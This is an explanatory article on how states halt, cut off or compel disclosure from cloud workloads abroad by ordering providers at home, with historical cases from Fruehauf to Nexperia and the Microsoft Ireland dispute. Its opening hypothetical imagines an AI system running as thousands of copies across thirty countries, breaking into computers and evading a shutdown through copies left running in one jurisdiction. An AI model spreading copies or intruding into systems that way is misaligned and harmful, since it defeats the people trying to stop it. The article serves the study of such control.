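# Orders to cloud providers through their home-country headquarters

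## How a government reaches foreign data centers through a company's headquarters

Governments can act on computers in other countries by giving orders to the companies that run them. This method depends on where a company has its headquarters, and it has become more important with cloud computing, in which customers rent computing power over the internet instead of buying machines. A handful of cloud companies, known as hyperscalers, run very large data centers in dozens of countries. The biggest are Amazon, Microsoft and Google, all American, followed by the Chinese companies Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent. In 2013, US prosecutors who wanted emails that Microsoft kept in Ireland served a warrant on Microsoft in the United States. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department cut foreign nationals everywhere off from two AI models with an order to just one American company, the AI developer Anthropic.

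Suppose an AI system runs as several thousand copies in data centers in thirty countries, and a government wants every copy stopped, perhaps because the system is breaking into other people's computers. The government could ask the authorities in all thirty countries to act, but each would follow its own legal procedure at its own speed, and if even one refused, someone could use the copies still running there to start new ones. Alternatively, the government could order the three or four companies whose machines the copies run on to stop them in every country.

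A provider groups its data centers in one area into a region, which it sells to customers as a single location, such as Frankfurt or Mumbai. A workload is a program, or a set of programs working together, that a customer runs in a region. The host state is the country where the data center stands, and the home state is the country where the provider has its headquarters. For a Microsoft data center in Dublin, the host state is Ireland and the home state is the United States.

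The company that runs a foreign data center is often a subsidiary, formed under the host state's law but owned by a parent company in the home country. A subsidiary is a separate legal person, with its own directors, employees and debts, and it must obey the law of the country where it operates. But the parent, as shareholder, can replace the directors. In a cloud business, the parent's engineers also write and operate much of the software, and the subsidiary's machines are of little use without it.

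### Making rules abroad, using force at home

International law gives states several grounds for claiming jurisdiction, and *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) discusses the two most relevant here. Under the territorial principle, a state may regulate conduct that occurs on its territory or has substantial effects there. Under the nationality principle, it may regulate its nationals, including companies, even when they act abroad. Both principles can apply to the same data center. For example, Germany has a claim to regulate an Amazon data center in Frankfurt because it is in Germany, and the United States has a claim because Amazon is American.

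States are much more restricted in enforcing laws abroad than in passing laws about conduct there. In the 1927 *Lotus* case, the Permanent Court of International Justice said that a state may not exercise its power in any form on another state's territory unless some rule permits it. So the US Congress can pass a law about what American companies do in Frankfurt, but FBI agents can't enter a data center there and unplug the servers unless Germany agrees.

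A government can reach a foreign data center through the company's headquarters without sending officials across a border, because all the coercion happens at home. US officials, for example, serve the order on a parent company in Washington State or California. If the parent refuses, a court there can fine it, daily if necessary, and seize its bank accounts and buildings. Prosecutors can also charge the executives, who mostly live in the same country. Under the main US sanctions statute, a willful violation can mean up to 20 years in prison. To comply, the parent either tells the subsidiary's managers what to do or has its own engineers send a command over the network.

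The host state may well object that a command typed in Seattle to stop machines in Frankfurt is effectively an exercise of American power on German soil. It can also threaten the subsidiary's people and property with penalties, leaving the company under threat from both governments. The home state's leverage therefore depends on how much the company has at home. A firm with little more than a registered address there could simply leave. The American hyperscalers have their senior staff, their stock market listings and a very large share of their machines in the United States, and it is hard to see how they could leave. Even so, Richardson and colleagues warn against equating a claim to jurisdiction with control, which also depends on enforcement power, the company's cooperation and existing international agreements.

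### Disclosure, cutoff and halt orders

Suppose a customer rents 200 machines in the Frankfurt region to run a chatbot. A disclosure order requires the provider to hand over data it holds, such as the chatbot's stored conversations. The chatbot keeps running, and the customer may never find out. A cutoff order requires the provider to stop serving a named customer or a class of customers, such as everyone in a certain country. The provider closes the account and can rent the 200 machines to somebody else. A halt order requires the provider to stop running the workload, whoever the customer is. If forty other customers, none of whom has done anything wrong, run copies of the same chatbot in eleven other regions, the provider has to stop those copies too.

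Politicians often conflate the power to demand data with the power to cut off service. When Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technology sovereignty, presented a package of proposals in June 2026, one stated aim was that "nobody has a kill switch" over Europe's critical systems. At the same press conference, Virkkunen singled out the US CLOUD Act, which concerns handing over data. Chavez (2026), in *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm*, objects that this combines two powers with separate legal foundations. The disclosure power, or "long arm", rests on the CLOUD Act and Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets the US government compel providers to secretly help it surveil foreigners abroad. The power to cut off service, or "kill switch", comes mainly from sanctions and export controls. Through sanctions, mostly under the International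 Emergency Economic Powers Act, the Treasury Department can make it unlawful for American firms to do business with a designated person or organization. Through export controls, the Commerce Department can bar the supply of US technology to a listed party, or by destination, end use or category of user, including nationality.

Chavez has no separate category for halt orders, which is understandable because a broad enough cutoff can end in a halt. Anthropic complied with the June 2026 order, which covered only foreign nationals, by disabling both models for everyone. But a halt requires a provider to know what is running on its machines, in accounts whose owners may have every reason not to tell it, whereas a cutoff requires it to know who its customers are, which it mostly does because it bills them. Also, a statute that requires a company to copy data out of Dublin does not require it to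 switch anything off there.

### Hubs and the states that command them

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman (2019) set out the general theory behind this, "weaponized interdependence", in a paper of the same name. In most large economic networks, a few nodes (banks, say, or internet exchanges) have far more connections than the rest. This happens because newcomers prefer to connect to nodes that already have many connections, a service becomes more valuable as more people use it, and the central nodes learn faster than the others. Businesses build these hubs for efficiency and profit, without a political plan, but a state with authority over a hub has power over everyone who depends on it.

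That power takes two forms. In the panopticon effect, named after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building where a central observer can watch everyone, the state uses the hub to collect information that passes through it. In the chokepoint effect, the state limits or penalizes other parties' use of the hub. Disclosure orders are examples of the panopticon effect, and cutoff orders are examples of the chokepoint effect. A halt order is closest to the chokepoint effect, but it targets an activity at the hub rather than a party outside it.

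Farrell and Newman argue that a state needs both authority over a network's hub and domestic institutions through which to use it. They compared two networks. In financial messaging, where banks depend on the SWIFT system to send each other payment instructions, the United States and its allies could both gather information and cut others off, so long as they agreed. On the internet, the United States could oblige companies to provide information, but in 2019 it had no institutions for demanding that other states be cut out. According to Chavez, the June 2026 order was the first time the US government had used export controls to pull a working AI model off the market. The order doesn't refute Farrell and Newman, who were writing about internet communications and not AI services, but it does mean the United States has such an institution for at least some of what now runs over the internet.

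In *Weaponised interdependence in a bipolar world*, Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins (2025) apply the theory to clouds and identify the firm, rather than the cable landing point, as the hub that matters. Consortia of national telephone companies built the early undersea fiber-optic cables. Nearly all of the transatlantic ones came ashore at a few landing points in the United States and Britain, whose governments could exploit them because they controlled the territory. Since about 2010, individual hyperscalers have been laying cables between their own data centers. The cables and data centers are spreading geographically while their ownership is becoming more concentrated. The firm's home state now has the leverage, through laws that bind its companies abroad.

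In the same study, Lehdonvirta and colleagues took a census of six hyperscalers' infrastructure in October 2023, covering 37 countries outside the United States and China. They found that countries host more American or Chinese cloud infrastructure the more they import from that country, and much less if they have a history of conflict with it. They read this as a sign that host governments choose whom to depend on, though a single snapshot can't prove the direction of cause. If they are right, an American order to headquarters reaches furthest in friendly countries and hardly at all in hostile ones, and a government that wanted workloads stopped in Chinese companies' data centers would have to ask Beijing to order it.

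### Who runs the machines

How much computing a home state could reach in this way is hard to establish, because companies and governments keep much of the information secret. The most direct attempt is a review by Richardson and colleagues of 775 data center projects outside the United States, including planned ones, which together represent $360 billion of investment. They searched for projects in 193 countries until the third quarter of 2024, using an AI search tool with a standard question and then checking the sources by hand, and found projects in 123. They counted a company as the operator if it ran the data center or provided cloud services from it. Because chip counts are public for few projects, the researchers used investment value as a stand-in for computing capacity.

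| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment value | Share of value, AI projects only |
|---|---|---|---|
| US company | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese company (in China or abroad) | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| Other company from the host state | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| Other foreign company | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| No operator identified | 53% | 36% | 25% |

US companies thus run fewer than one in five projects but about half the value, because their projects tend to be larger. To calculate a worldwide figure, the review starts with an estimate by the market research firm Synergy that 54% of capacity is on US soil, where the US government already has territorial jurisdiction. It then adds the American-run share of the remainder, which gives 0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48) = 0.76, or 76%. The same calculation gives 80% for AI data centers.

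The review stresses that these numbers are rough. Public information on Chinese data centers is scarce, which probably makes 76% too high. Projects with no known operator may make it too low, since US firms account for about 75% of the value of projects whose operator is known. The sum also mixes two populations, because Synergy's 54% refers to hyperscale data centers, while the 775 projects include government supercomputers and national clouds. "Operator" is a broad term here. The review's starting list of US operators includes Equinix, whose main business is renting space and power to customers who bring their own servers. Such a company can cut the electricity but can't stop individual programs while leaving others running.

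A second count uses a different base and reaches a similar result. *AI Compute Sovereignty*, by Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, divides control of AI computing into three levels: how much of it is on a country's territory, the nationality of the companies that own the data centers, and the nationality of the chip vendors. The study covers nine public cloud providers (the six hyperscalers and three European firms) with about 70% of the world market. These providers had 225 regions, of which 132 had AI chips, in 33 countries, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*. US companies ran 87 of the 132, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six, according to a 2025 New York Times article reprinted by the NZ Herald. US companies ran 63 of their regions outside the United States, and Chinese companies ran 19 of theirs outside China.

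Thirty-three countries have some AI computing on their territory, but only the United States, China and a few European countries are home to the companies that provide it. Nearly everyone depends on chips from one American vendor, Nvidia, including the Chinese providers in all but three of their data centers abroad. Washington can stop Nvidia from selling more chips to a country, but this does little to stop what is already running there, because the existing chips will keep working. This is why Richardson and colleagues see the companies that operate data centers as a complement to export controls.

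Counting cloud regions ignores differences in their size, and a disproportionate share of the largest AI clusters are in the United States. According to a Carnegie Endowment comparison (2026), all the major publicly reported AI data centers in Europe combined appear to have less computing power than the single cluster Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana. For systems that need computing on that scale, the United States can often rely on its territorial jurisdiction alone.

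A cloud provider's nationality matters most in Europe, because so much European computing is rented from foreign companies. European providers' share of their own cloud market fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has stayed there, according to Synergy Research Group's *European Cloud Providers’ Local Market Share Now Holds Steady at 15%* (2025). Their revenues more than tripled between 2017 and 2024, but the market grew sixfold, to €61 billion. Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold 70% of it, and the largest European providers, SAP and Deutsche Telekom, hold 2% each. European companies and administrations have since been turning more to local suppliers, but the three American firms still largely dominated the market in November 2026, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Cloud souverain* (2026). Worldwide, the three took 67% of spending on cloud infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026,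 according to *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026* (Haranas, 2026). Anthropic and SpaceX entered the top ten for the first time in the third quarter, according to *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026). Both are American, so their business is still within Washington's reach, but Washington would need to send orders to more companies.

Market shares measure what customers spend on rented computing, so they leave out the machines that companies, universities and governments run for themselves. The census of nine providers also leaves out small local clouds. These omissions matter for AI because developers of open-weight models publish the trained model for anyone to download and run. Ansari (2026) points out in *Beyond Training* that rules working only through the hyperscalers would leave such models ungoverned wherever people run them on other hardware. For example, an order to Amazon, Microsoft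 and Google would stop the copies on their machines but not a copy on a university's own server.

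## Host states that took control of subsidiaries: Fruehauf, Dresser and Nexperia

A parent company can carry out its government's orders abroad only while it controls its subsidiaries there, and a host state can take that control away. A court in the host state can appoint an administrator to run the subsidiary in place of its directors. The government can requisition the subsidiary's services by ordering it to do particular work in the national interest. It can also leave the managers in place and threaten to fine them if they obey the foreign order. France, Britain and the Netherlands used these tools against American controls between 1965 and 1982, and the Netherlands used similar ones against a Chinese parent in 2025.

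### Fruehauf, 1965

In late 1964, the French truck maker Berliet ordered trailers from Fruehauf-France, planning to export them to China. Fruehauf-France was a French company, but shareholders affiliated with the Fruehauf Corporation of Detroit held a majority of it, according to Quimbee's case brief *Fruehauf Corp. v. Massardy*. Their stake was about two-thirds, and Americans held five of the eight board seats. The United States banned nearly all trade with China at the time, including trade by foreign companies under American control. In January 1965, the US Treasury ordered the Detroit company to have the contract dropped. Fruehauf-France asked Berliet to release it from the contract, but Berliet refused.

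Massardy and the other French directors went to the commercial court in Corbeil. On February 16, about a month after the Treasury's order, the court appointed a temporary administrator to run Fruehauf-France for three months and deliver the trailers. The American side appealed, and on May 22 the Paris Court of Appeal upheld the appointment.

The appeal judges relied on French company law and did not rule on whether the United States was entitled to ban the sale. Majority shareholders normally decide who runs a French company, but a judge may step in if they use that power against the company's interests. Berliet took about 40% of Fruehauf-France's exports and could have claimed more than five million francs in damages if the trailers never arrived. The court found that failing to deliver the trailers would ruin the company and put more than 600 people out of work.

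The Treasury then dropped the matter. Its rules applied to companies that Americans controlled, and it accepted that Americans didn't control Fruehauf-France while the administrator was in charge. This was convenient for everyone, because the Detroit company had tried to obey until a French court stopped it, and neither government had to back down in public. It also helped that the administrator needed very little from Detroit. Fruehauf-France already had the factory, workers and designs, and trailers are fairly simple to build.

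### The Soviet gas pipeline, 1982

In December 1981, after Poland declared martial law, President Reagan banned American sales of oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union. The Soviets were building a pipeline to carry Siberian gas to Western Europe, and European companies were to supply the compressors that push the gas along. The ban stopped General Electric from exporting the patented rotors these compressors needed, according to the Congressional Research Service (1982). France and West Germany continued to support the pipeline. In June 1982, Reagan extended the ban to the overseas subsidiaries of American firms and to foreign firms that used American technology under license.

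Washington thus claimed authority over subsidiaries because Americans owned them, and over independent licensees because of their contracts. A second Congressional Research Service (1982) report explains that since the early 1950s, the US had required anyone abroad who bought or licensed American technology to promise to follow US rules when selling the technology, or products made with it, to third countries.

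Dresser France, a subsidiary of the Texas company Dresser Industries, was due to supply 21 compressors built with its parent's technology, according to the law review note *Dresser Industries and the EAA*. It stopped work after the June order. On August 23, the French government requisitioned the company's services under a 1959 ordinance and ordered it to deliver. That same day, Dresser and its subsidiary sued in Washington to stop the Commerce Department from punishing them, according to Judge Joyce Hens Green's order in the case. Dresser France shipped three compressors on August 26, and the department responded with a denial order, which bars a company from receiving American goods and technology. The department later narrowed the order to oil and gas equipment. Companies in Italy, West Germany and Britain also received denial orders, and *International Trade Administration, Department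 of Commerce Orders to U.S. Foreign Subsidiaries* (1982) collects them.

The requisition got the finished compressors onto a ship within three days, but it couldn't force the American parent to keep supporting the factory. Dresser France's engineers relied on design data from a company computer in Pittsburgh, and Dresser cut their connection to it after the denial order. The factory could still complete machines it had already designed, but it had trouble bidding for new work.

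Britain left its companies' managers in place and used a law it had passed for such conflicts. The Protection of Trading Interests Act 1980, a blocking statute of the kind the European Union later adopted, allows a minister to forbid companies in Britain to comply with foreign trade measures that damage British trading interests. At the end of June 1982, the trade secretary declared that the American controls were such a measure, and in early August he directed four companies to disregard them. Any of the four that complied with the controls risked an unlimited fine. One was John Brown Engineering, an independent Scottish company that built turbines for the pipeline under a General Electric license. It began shipping them and received an American denial order in September. But it could complete only as many turbines as it had rotors for, because the rotors came from General Electric, which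 British ministers could not order to send more.

Sensor Nederland, a Dutch company with a parent in Houston, had agreed to sell a French firm 2,400 strings of geophones (instruments that detect ground vibrations) for delivery to the Soviet Union. When the US extended its controls, Sensor refused to deliver. The French firm sued in the Netherlands, and Sensor pleaded that the embargo left it no choice. In *Compagnie Européenne des Pétroles SA v. Sensor Nederland BV*, decided on September 17, 1982, the district court in The Hague considered whether international law let the US President impose an embargo on a company outside the United States.

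The judge found that the nationality principle didn't apply, because under a 1956 treaty between the United States and the Netherlands, a company formed under Dutch law counted as Dutch, whoever owned its shares. The effects doctrine didn't apply either, because a sale from the Netherlands to the Soviet Union had no direct effect on American territory that would justify jurisdiction. Under Dutch law, the embargo therefore didn't excuse Sensor from delivering. The judge gave Sensor a month to deliver and set a penalty of 10,000 guilders for each day after that.

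Opinion in Washington was divided over whether the controls were worth the quarrel. The Heritage Foundation's *Standing Firm on the Pipeline* (1982) praised the government's toughness for drawing attention to the weakness of the Soviet economy. But the CIA's *Outlook for the Siberia-to-Western Europe Natural Gas Pipeline* judged it most likely that the French firm Alsthom-Atlantique would make 40 rotors to General Electric's design under an existing contract, as the French government had announced. The agency expected the Soviets to have serious difficulty only if they had to rely mainly on their own resources.

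On November 13, five months after extending the controls, Reagan withdrew them along with the denial orders. He credited an agreement among the allies on trade with the Soviet bloc, but France denied being a party to it. It's hard to say how much the requisition, the British directions and the Dutch judgment contributed to his decision, but by then it was clear that American orders to European companies would not stop the pipeline.

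### Nexperia, from 2025

Nexperia, headquartered in Nijmegen in the Netherlands, makes basic chips that carmakers and electronics companies buy in enormous numbers. The Chinese company Wingtech has indirectly owned it since 2019, according to the law firm Loyens & Loeff. Nexperia's plants in Hamburg and Manchester make silicon wafers, and its plants in China, Malaysia and the Philippines cut the wafers into chips, package them and test them. The Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs' *Bedrijfslevenbeleid* (2025), a letter to parliament, states that neither stage can run without the other.

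On September 30, 2025, the economic affairs minister, Vincent Karremans, invoked the Goods Availability Act, which no minister had used since it came into force in 1952. The order prohibited Nexperia from changing its assets, intellectual property, business activities or staff for one year (Taylor Wessing, 2025). The minister could block or reverse company decisions that threatened Nexperia's future in Europe, but normal production could continue (Government of the Netherlands, *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act*, 2025). In the letter to parliament, Karremans accused the chief executive, Wingtech's founder Zhang Xuezheng, of moving equipment, money and know-how to a foreign company that Zhang controlled. Karremans wrote that without the order, Nexperia's wafer production would soon have left Europe.

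The day after the order, some of Nexperia's directors applied to the Enterprise Chamber of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal, which hears disputes over how companies are run. By October 7, the chamber had suspended Zhang, appointed a temporary director with the deciding vote and transferred all but one of the shares to an administrator. In its *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025), the Dutch government denies any part in this decision. In February 2026, the court ordered an investigation into the company and kept its measures in place. According to the court's *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia*, the minister's order played no role, and the shares still belong to Wingtech's holding company, which has lost its majority of the votes only temporarily.

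The two measures were legally separate, but each made the other more useful. The state joined the court case as an interested party to explain its order, and the minister later cited the court's measures as a reason it was safe to suspend that order. As in Fruehauf, the company's directors went to court, and the judges decided according to the company's interests. A court-appointed administrator is therefore a less openly hostile tool than a requisition, although Wingtech still lost control of its subsidiary, as Fruehauf's American owners had in 1965.

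China's Commerce Ministry retaliated on October 4 by banning the export of certain components made by Nexperia's Chinese plants. The resulting chip shortage halted some customers' production. Two weeks after the ban, the Chinese unit told its staff to disregard the Dutch head office, according to Caixin Global's *Wingtech's Nexperia China unit tells staff to ignore Dutch parent* (2025). In early November, the United States and China announced an arrangement to resume exports. Karremans suspended the order on November 19, seven weeks after issuing it, but Nexperia still had to report any transfer of equipment or knowledge between its sites.

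The Dutch had gained control of Nexperia's headquarters in a week, but not of its factories in China. There, China was the host state, and local managers ignored instructions from the foreign parent in Nijmegen. Wingtech's chairman said about 80% of Nexperia's capacity for finished products was in mainland China, according to S&P Global. The Dongguan plant alone had accounted for about 70% of shipments, an executive of the Chinese unit said in Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute*. After the split, the plant could no longer get wafers from Europe, and the Dutch side could no longer use it.

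Each half has since been trying to replace the other. The Chinese unit began looking for wafers in late 2025 and brought in a new type from Chinese manufacturers at the end of March 2026. It claims to have gone from the wafer cutoff to mass production in under 11 months (Zhang, *Nexperia China bounces back with global launch after Dutch wafer ban*, 2026). The Dutch half is adding capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines and using outside manufacturers. Nexperia's 2025 revenue fell by only about 1%, to $2.04 billion, but the company was still whole for nine months of that year. It also booked $1.18 billion in one-off losses after losing control of five Chinese subsidiaries (Evertiq, *Nexperia books $1.18bn in one-off losses after losing control of Chinese units*, 2026).

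Fourteen months after the minister's order, the dispute continues in the courts of both countries. On November 11, 2026, the Enterprise Chamber ordered Wingtech, Zhang Xuezheng and the Chinese unit to stop interfering in Nexperia's business, according to Reuters' *Dutch court orders extra measures in Nexperia-Wingtech fight* (2026). Wingtech must also withdraw two claims from a lawsuit in Dongguan, and it says the fines could reach €300 million, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026). It plans to appeal and argues that the ruling has no legal effect in China, where a court froze 2.14 billion yuan of Nexperia's assets in August. The court-appointed officials are now looking for investors. The interim chief executive, Stefan Tilger, thinks the company's two halves could still reunite, according to TechNode's *Nexperia interim CEO says chipmaker could still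 reunite with China operations* (2026).

### Running a cloud region without its parent

If the United States ordered Amazon to stop workloads in Frankfurt and Germany wanted them to continue, a German court could perhaps appoint an administrator for the local subsidiary. The administrator would take charge of its buildings, servers, power contracts and employees, most of whom guard the site, run the cooling and replace broken parts. But customers also depend on the control plane, the software that creates, changes, authorizes and deletes cloud resources, and most of the engineers who maintain it live outside Germany. The court would have no power over an engineer in Seattle, just as the French government had none over the computer in Pittsburgh.

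A factory that is cut off from its parent company can keep running for a while on the parts and drawings it already has. Dresser France could ship finished compressors, and John Brown could use up its rotors. Programs in a cloud region may also keep running after the link to the parent breaks, but restarting them, admitting users and fixing security flaws can depend on the parent's systems. The parent can also act much faster than the host state. The French court took about a month to appoint its administrator, the French government took two months to requisition Dresser France, and the Dutch court took a week. An engineer at headquarters might need only minutes to send a command that stops the machines, and an administrator who arrived the next day would have to work out how to restart them.

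Nexperia's Chinese unit said that on the evening of March 3, 2026, the Dutch headquarters disabled all its employees' office accounts, blocking their access to company software and disrupting some production, according to Reuters. Nexperia (2026) firmly rejected the allegation that it had stopped the unit from working. If the Chinese account is correct, the unit had most operations running again by March 6 because staff can run the machines that cut and package chips without office accounts. In a cloud region, by contrast, access to the parent's software is a large part of what customers pay for.

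Finding a substitute would also be harder. Nexperia's Chinese unit took most of a year to bring replacement wafers into production even though many companies make them, and only Amazon makes its control plane. Without Amazon's help, the administrator would probably have to install other software on the servers and move customers' programs to it. That could take months and might fail for customers whose data only the parent's systems can decrypt.

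Replacing the parent's managers might not end the American claim either. In 1965, the Treasury could drop the case because its rules depended on American control of the company. The 1982 controls also covered American technology held by independent foreign firms. A seized Amazon region would rely on American software and chips, and the US government could forbid American companies to repair or update them.

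All these host-state tools worked best when a subsidiary could do the work and only its parent's instructions prevented it. For a cloud region, the threat of seizure might be more useful than seizure itself. Amazon would know that it could lose data centers worth billions of dollars if it stopped the Frankfurt machines, so it might challenge the American order in court before sending any command.

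## The Microsoft Ireland email case, 2013 to 2018

In December 2013, Microsoft challenged a demand from US prosecutors for emails it stored in Dublin. The case lasted more than four years and ended at the Supreme Court without a ruling on the main question. The order required Microsoft to disclose data, not to stop running any service. But federal judges had to decide where an act takes place when someone in the United States sends a command to a computer in Ireland.

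### The warrant and the emails

On December 4, 2013, a federal magistrate judge in New York issued a warrant for the contents and records of one MSN email account. He had found probable cause to believe that someone was using the account for drug trafficking, according to *Microsoft v. United States* (2016), a ruling by the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York. He issued the warrant under the Stored Communications Act, a 1986 statute that restricts when email companies may disclose customers' messages and sets out how the government can force them to. The government served the warrant at Microsoft's headquarters in Redmond, Washington.

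When people opened an account, Microsoft asked where they were from and didn't check the answer. It used the answer to choose a data center near them, because email gets slower with distance. For some countries this was in Dublin, at a center that Microsoft's Irish subsidiary leased and operated. Once an account had moved there, Microsoft deleted the messages from its American servers and kept no backups in the United States, according to a manager's declaration in the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Microsoft Joint Appendix* (2017). It kept only a few records in the United States, such as the user's name and country. Microsoft gave prosecutors those records but refused to hand over the emails.

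Microsoft could retrieve the emails without sending anyone to Dublin. Its compliance team in California and Washington State handled search warrants using a program that found an account and collected its contents from whichever server held them. A Microsoft manager had declared that the only way to reach the emails was "from the Dublin datacenter", but the Second Circuit pointed out that this didn't mean an employee had to be there.

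Microsoft was asking American prosecutors to accept a rule it already applied to the Irish police. If the Irish police wanted emails stored in Dublin, they served an Irish warrant on a Microsoft employee in Ireland, who had seven days to produce them. If the emails were stored in the United States, the employee refused and referred the police to the mutual legal assistance treaty between the two countries. Under such a treaty, the police in one country ask the other country's government to collect evidence for them.

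### Bank records and the control test

James Francis, the magistrate judge who had issued the warrant, rejected Microsoft's challenge in *In the Matter of a Warrant to Search a Certain E-Mail Account* (Francis, 2014). He accepted that American judges can't authorize searches of buildings in Ireland. But he thought this warrant was a hybrid. Prosecutors obtained it like a search warrant, by showing a judge probable cause, then carried it out like a subpoena, which orders a person to produce something. They served it on Microsoft and waited for Microsoft to collect the emails, and no officer entered a data center.

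The difference mattered because a subpoena covers whatever is in the recipient's possession, custody or control, wherever it is. Courts had developed this rule in disputes over paper records, many of them held by banks. In 1968, the Second Circuit held that the risk of civil liability in Germany did not excuse First National City Bank from producing records it kept in Frankfurt. In 1983, the same court made the commodities trader Marc Rich & Co. produce records from Switzerland for a tax investigation. A year later, another appeals court upheld fines of $25,000 a day against the Bank of Nova Scotia, which had been slow to produce records from its Caribbean branches, where secrecy laws protected them.

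Prosecutors had served the Bank of Nova Scotia at its Miami office, although its headquarters were in Canada. A government may therefore not need to be a company's home state to obtain its documents, but the company must have a local office to serve, assets from which to collect a fine, and access to the documents. Microsoft's position was weaker than the bank's on this point because both its headquarters and the staff who could retrieve the emails were in the United States.

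Francis also worried that if Microsoft won, a criminal in New York could put emails out of reach by claiming to live abroad. Treaty requests were slow, the other government could refuse them, and the United States had no such treaty with many countries. He did not consider the warrant extraterritorial, because it required Microsoft to act only within the United States. In his view, a search happens when a person can see the information, and nobody would see these emails until they reached the United States.

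Loretta Preska, the chief judge of the district court, upheld his decision on July 31, 2014, immediately after hearing argument. Microsoft still refused to comply, and on September 8 she held it in contempt. Both sides had asked for the contempt finding to make sure that the appeals court could hear the case, and they agreed that Microsoft need not pay a fine in the meantime. The case is therefore little evidence of how long a hyperscaler would hold out against daily penalties like the bank's.

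Microsoft also had a commercial reason to fight. Rajesh Jha, one of its vice presidents, declared that some foreign customers were putting off a move to the cloud and that others had chosen providers outside the United States. Some customers had mentioned Francis's decision.

### The Second Circuit puts the act in Dublin

On July 14, 2016, a three-judge panel of the Second Circuit ruled unanimously for Microsoft. Judge Susan Carney's majority opinion relied on the presumption against extraterritoriality, under which American courts assume that a statute applies only within the United States unless Congress clearly indicates otherwise. The presumption is meant to keep judges from causing conflicts with other countries that Congress never intended.

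In *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* (2010), the Supreme Court set out two steps for applying the presumption that US statutes apply only within the United States. A court first looks for a clear sign that Congress wanted the statute to apply abroad. If it finds none, it identifies the statute's "focus", which is what Congress was mainly trying to regulate or protect, and works out where the conduct relevant to that focus happened. If that conduct happened in the United States, the court can apply the statute even if other conduct occurred abroad. The investors in *Morrison* complained of deception in Florida, but they had bought their shares in Australia. They lost because the Supreme Court decided that the securities law focused on the purchase and sale of shares.

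In Microsoft's case, the government conceded at the first step that the warrant provisions did not apply abroad, so the outcome depended on the provisions' focus. The government argued that the focus was disclosure, which would happen in the United States. The Second Circuit decided it was the privacy of stored messages. Congress had passed the statute as part of the Electronic Communications Privacy Act, and the statute generally forbids providers to disclose messages, with government access as an exception. Congress had also chosen the word "warrant", which traditionally refers to searches of particular places within the country.

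The judges then decided that Microsoft would invade the customer's privacy in Dublin, because it would seize the emails there as an agent of the government. They said the bank cases were different because a bank's account records belong to the bank, while Microsoft was storing messages that belonged to its customer.

The choice of Dublin is the weakest part of the opinion. The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, found only one paragraph that came close to explaining why the invasion of privacy happens where someone accesses the data. The paragraph's reasons are that the emails were in Dublin, that Microsoft would have to interact with the data center there, and that another country had jurisdiction over it. These are good reasons to take Ireland's interests seriously, but they don't explain why reading a disk in Dublin should count for more than the command from Redmond that caused it.

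Gerard Lynch (2016), a judge on the panel, agreed with the result but called it "a very close case". He wrote that Microsoft's employees could do everything the warrant required from their desks in the United States, and that privacy has no obvious location. He also disliked making the customer's protection depend on Microsoft's business decisions, since the company could move the emails to an American server whenever it liked.

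The customer's nationality mattered to Lynch, although nobody in the case had established it. He thought the Irish government would have good reason to complain if the customer was an Irish person who had signed up in Ireland, but much less if the customer was an American living in the United States who had lied about where he lived. Lynch ruled for Microsoft because he saw no sign that Congress had thought about foreign servers in 1986. He urged Congress to consider them now, and suggested that it could set different rules for different nationalities or for very serious crimes.

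### An even split, and Google's scattered files

The government asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, but on January 24, 2017, the eligible judges split four to four, which left Microsoft's victory in place. The Second Circuit's *Microsoft Corp. v. United States* (2017) collects the opinions from both sides. Judge Dennis Jacobs, who wanted a rehearing, thought the dispute over location was a distraction because Microsoft "need only touch some keys in Redmond, Washington" to get the emails.

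José Cabranes and Reena Raggi argued in more detail from the statute. They said Microsoft could already read its Dublin servers and bring the emails to Redmond without a warrant or the customer's permission. The statute restricted what Microsoft could disclose to others, so even if the statute's focus was privacy, the relevant act was the disclosure to prosecutors in the United States. Raggi added that a search warrant is directed at a place, while this warrant was directed at a person, Microsoft, which was in the United States.

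The dissenters' reading of the 1986 statute seems stronger than the majority's. But Carney replied that it would make almost every demand domestic, because the US government nearly always receives its evidence in the United States. She imagined a warrant served on the American branch of an Irish company, for emails that an Irish citizen had stored in Ireland and that Irish law protected. Under the dissenters' reasoning, even this would be a purely American matter if the branch could open the emails. Cabranes answered that a judge would still need probable cause to believe that the emails concerned a crime in the United States. That requirement limits the power, but it isn't really a reason for Ireland to have no say.

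Google's systems made the Second Circuit's rule look less workable. Google's software split an account across several data centers and moved the pieces around for efficiency. After the 2016 ruling, Google began handing over only the pieces that were in the United States when a warrant arrived. But according to Cabranes's dissent, only employees in the United States could put together a whole account, so a treaty request to the country where a piece was stored might not recover it either.

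Prosecutors took Google to court elsewhere in the country. In *In re Search Warrant No. 16-1061-M to Google*, the company had produced the data it could confirm was in the United States and cited the Microsoft ruling to justify withholding the rest. In February 2017, a magistrate judge in Philadelphia ordered it to comply in full. He reasoned that copying a file to California doesn't interfere with the customer's possession of it, and that the invasion of privacy would happen when investigators read it in the United States. A magistrate judge in San Francisco also ruled against Google that April. Google could therefore have to produce a foreign file in Pennsylvania that it was free to withhold in New York.

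### The Supreme Court and Ireland's brief

In June 2017, the government asked the Supreme Court to review the Microsoft case in the U.S. Solicitor General's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*. It argued that a warrant requiring an American company to disclose data in the United States was a domestic use of the statute, wherever the company had chosen to store the data. It also said that the Second Circuit's ruling was obstructing criminal investigations, and 33 states supported the government. Microsoft replied that prosecutors were making it reach into another country to take a customer's private correspondence. It argued that if Congress wanted to give prosecutors that power, Congress should update the statute and weigh the effect on foreign relations itself.

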